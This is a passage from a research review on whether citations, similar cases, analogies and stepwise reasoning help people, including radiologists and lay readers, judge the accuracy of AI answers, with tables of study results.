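Whether a citation should count as a good sign depends on how often citations support the text they are attached to. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that links in commercial chatbots sometimes misrepresent the source or lead to one that does not exist. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives figures from an audit of AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises figures from two other benchmarks, DRBench and DRACO.

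| System | Measure | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI search engines | Citation accuracy | 40–68% | *DeepTRACE* |
| GPT-5 with deep research | Citation accuracy | 79% | *DeepTRACE* |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Citation accuracy (DRBench) | 78% | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* |
| Claude with search | Citation accuracy (DRBench) | 94% | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* |
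| Best system on DRACO | Citation quality | 65% | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* |

The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so the rows do not form a ranking. Most of the systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. CORA falls in the same range. On questions that three physicians had rated, they judged 60.6% of CORA's cited passages to be supportive.

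Even a fairly high rate leaves many answers with at least one bad citation. In the real conversations that *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed, ChatGPT cited about four pages per response. If each citation supports its claim 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is

0.8⁴ = 41%

If a reader opens one of the four sources and finds that it supports the answer, the chance that all four citations are good rises only to 51%. Stopping at the first source that agrees, as some participants did in *The Decision to Verify*, therefore leaves about an even chance that at least one of the other three is bad.

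A claim with a bad citation may still be true, however, because the model can state a fact correctly and attach the wrong page to it. CORA's answers were right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supportive passage, and 66% of the time when they found none. A failed citation is a good reason to look further, but a physician who rejected every answer without a supportive passage would have rejected about two right answers for each wrong one.

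## How the task and the user's knowledge change which format helps

Checking an explanation takes knowledge, and how much depends on the question and the format, so the best format for one reader may be useless to another. Anyone who reads English can find a mention of echidnas in an encyclopaedia entry, but some physicians who read highlighted passages about skin disease still changed right answers to wrong ones.

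### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Before today's chatbots existed, *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks in which people received predictions from a machine-learning model. In one, 782 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 judged whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

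Each participant made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the model's prediction on the screen. Some saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of four explanations:

| Explanation | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each kind of information matters to the model in general |
| Feature contribution | How far each fact pushed this prediction one way or the other |
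| Nearest neighbours | The most similar past cases |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the model to predict something else |

The researchers looked for three benefits: a better understanding of the model, a better sense of when it is unsure, and calibrated trust, which means trusting the model as much as it deserves. On the forest task, many of the explanations produced none of these benefits. On the reoffending task, feature contributions produced more of them than the other formats did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust on that task, although people are thought to explain their own decisions this way. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that explanations with supposedly human-friendly properties have given inconsistent results.

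A longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports the same pattern in three experiments. Feature contributions kept their advantage on the more familiar task even when the model was complex.

What people already know about the subject may explain the pattern. Most people will object if a model treats a long criminal record as a sign that somebody will not reoffend, but few can say whether it makes sense to treat a steep slope as a sign of spruce. No explanation could help the judge in the earlier example of 100 defendants with identical files, but real files differ. A model can weigh the facts in one of them badly, and a reader who knows something about crime may notice.

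However, the two tasks differ in more than familiarity, and participants may have cared more about crime than about trees. People who say they know about reoffending may also be wrong. Of the four explanations, only nearest neighbours, which shows similar cases, matches a format that chatbots commonly use.

Similar cases can help even on a subject few people know well. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2021 or later) describes an experiment in which 501 people used an image classifier to help them decide which mushrooms to pick.

 

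Photographs of the nearest examples improved people's decisions about mushrooms more than heat maps of the picture or labels for the concepts the network had detected. Most people can compare two photographs without knowing the name of either mushroom. The benefit varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

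These results are consistent with each other if readers need only enough knowledge to use the explanation, which may be much less than they would need to answer the question.

### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared explanation formats among experts. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

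A control group of 24 worked without AI. Another 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no reasoning, 30 saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and 23 saw a chain of steps leading to one diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote a separate response for each format, so its accuracy also varied by format. The table counts only the first diagnosis in the list as the AI's answer.

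| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Steps | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the accompanying reasons were correct and cases where they were not. With steps, GPT-4 never gave correct reasons for a wrong diagnosis.)

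Only the gain from steps was significant. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with steps as with the bare diagnosis, so the last column does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that steps help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the steps contained mistakes (94%) than when the steps were correct (91%). Mistakes should have made them more hesitant if they had been checking the reasoning closely.

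Part of the gain came from better advice. With steps, GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 than with the bare diagnosis. Suppose radiologists give the right diagnosis in 90% of cases where the AI is right and in C% of cases where it is wrong. One more right answer in 20 then raises their accuracy by

0.05 × (90 − C) points

Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, so C cannot be much above 70. The better advice would therefore account for between 1 and 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage of steps over the bare diagnosis. Steps still do better in a regression that adjusts for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, so the format may also have contributed.

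The researchers also compared the formats on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The published percentages imply only eight such cases. Radiologists were right 90% of the time with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with steps, compared with 78% without AI. Steps had no significant advantage in these cases. But given these high scores, the AI was probably right in nearly all eight, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format helps radiologists catch errors.

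GPT-4's list of five diagnoses had the wrong one first in seven cases. In three of these, the right diagnosis appeared further down, yet radiologists still gave the first one most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. That would explain why radiologists overlooked diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they preferred the first item to a correct one below it. Radiologists may also have made the same mistakes in these seven cases without the AI, because the study counted any matching diagnosis as following it.

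Specialisation did not change the ranking. On cases in their own field, specialists gained 13.0 points with steps, 7.9 with the bare diagnosis and 3.7 with the list, and only the gain from steps was significant. General radiologists also did best with steps, though the advantage of steps over the bare diagnosis was not quite significant. All participants could read a scan, so the experiment cannot show whether steps would help patients.

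### Experts and lay readers of the same text

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) tested how background affects judgements of accuracy. They asked nine AI experts and 11 lay people to rate the factual correctness of the same explanations of an AI's predictions about loans and diabetes risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of 20 user questions, raters saw one answer built from a fixed template and another written by an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1).

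| Content of the explanation | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay people: template | Lay people: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Chart of feature contributions | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge in text form | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

On average, experts rated the model's answers as less accurate than the templates, while lay people rated them as more accurate. Feustel and colleagues take this as a sign that lay readers rely too much on fluent text. But the difference in lay ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The two groups also gave the model's answers almost the same average rating, while lay people rated the templates almost a point lower than experts did. The templates were stiff and sometimes technical, so lay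 readers may have underrated accurate text because it was hard to follow.

The ratings for charts support the same conclusion. The model sometimes misread a chart on which the researchers had reversed the usual direction of the bars. Experts marked these answers down heavily. Lay people also rated them below the templates, though the difference was not significant. The template referred readers to the graph, so they had something to check. Lay people still preferred the model's version overall.

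Raters agreed barely more than expected by chance (0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though the figures include only the three most consistent raters in each group. The experts also specialised in AI, not in lending or diabetes, and all raters were told to use only the information on the screen. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read explanations of a model than of how knowing the subject affects their judgement.

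### Four kinds of question

Few studies yet compare formats across contexts and groups of users, as *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) points out. But each format lets users check different things, which suggests where each should work.

When readers can look up a fact, a cited source should help most because using it requires the least knowledge. A similar case helps only if it covers the same fact, stepwise reasoning gives readers more claims to look up, and an analogy provides no evidence for or against the answer. The experiments by Kim and by Si fit this prediction, but neither compared readers with different levels of knowledge.

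For a calculation, stepwise reasoning should help most, provided the reader can carry out each step. Zhou's students, who checked school arithmetic, rejected between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions when they saw the steps as plain text. Palod's participants, most of whom could not have solved their exam problems, rejected only 46% of wrong answers when they saw the full reasoning trace. The difference in readers' knowledge may explain the gap, but Palod's traces were also much longer.

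Other formats could help with parts of a calculation. A source can confirm a formula or a premise, such as the size of a Go board. A worked solution to a similar problem can show the right method. Someone checking the bathroom floor might notice that another solution converts inches to feet by dividing by 12, and work out that 120 inches is 10 feet. An everyday analogy, however, contains no numbers to check.

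A diagnosis combines a rule about what a sign means with an observation that the patient has the sign. A physician can check the rule against a cited guideline, and check the observation by looking in the scan for the signs named in the reasoning steps. Few patients could do either. They could compare photographs of similar cases, as people did with the mushrooms, but different diseases can look alike to an untrained eye. In the skin-lesion experiment, everyday analogies did not help lay people tell right advice from wrong.

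Physicians used cited sources in two studies, but neither study compared sources with another format. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when only one of the two was right, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the disagreements where CORA was right and 35% of those where the physician was right. Across all questions, physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

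*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reports that a board-certified radiologist diagnosed much more accurately with passages from Radiopaedia, an online reference work, than without help. This suggests that good passages can inform even a specialist, but the comparison involved one person and did not test whether passages help people notice a model's mistakes.

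In customer support, an article states the general rule, and past cases show how it applied to particular customers. Reinhard and colleagues expect agents to validate a response by comparing it with similar cases. An experienced agent will notice that a case about a browser does not apply to a phone, while a new agent may not know that the difference matters. Similar cases should therefore help experienced agents more, and a clearly worded article should help new ones. Stepwise reasoning should help agents who know the product well enough to spot a wrong step.

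In Reinhard and colleagues' second workshop, twelve customer-service experts found sources and alternative responses useful, but nobody counted the errors they caught. *Fact or Fiction* measured error detection but did not compare new and experienced agents, and its "analogical" explanations may not have been similar cases.

The table lists these predictions and the evidence for them. "Not tested" means that no experiment discussed so far covers the combination, although others may.

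| Question | Source | Similar case | Everyday analogy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to look up | Should help most. Tested: people caught more errors than with written explanations (Kim and colleagues, Si and colleagues) | Should help only if it covers the same fact. Not tested | Should not help. Not tested | Should help little unless the reader looks things up. Not tested against a bare answer |
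| Calculation | Should help with formulas and premises. Not tested | Should help readers compare methods. Not tested | Should not help. Not tested | Should help readers who can do each step. Partly tested: no experiment varied the reader's knowledge (Zhou and colleagues, Palod and colleagues) |
| Diagnosis | Should help experts check the rule. Partly tested: no group without sources (Chanda and colleagues) | Should help if the reader can compare images. Tested on mushrooms but not on patients (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*) | Should help little. Tested: no clear benefit (He and colleagues) | Should help experts look for signs. Tested: higher accuracy, but no more errors rejected than with a bare answer (Spitzer and colleagues) |
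| Support question | Should help new agents most. Partly tested: better detection, but no comparison of agents (*Fact or Fiction*) | Should help experienced agents most. Unclear whether *Fact or Fiction* tested it | Should help only if it comes from a reliable source. Not tested | Should help agents who know the product. Users' reactions only (Reinhard and colleagues) |

Some questions seem to need two formats. For example, a physician could check both the clinical signs and the rules if each reasoning step came with a guideline passage. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) found that people performed better when graphical explanations came with text or audio than when they came alone. But that result concerns the medium of the explanation, and combining formats can also do harm, as when Kim and colleagues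 added written explanations to sources.
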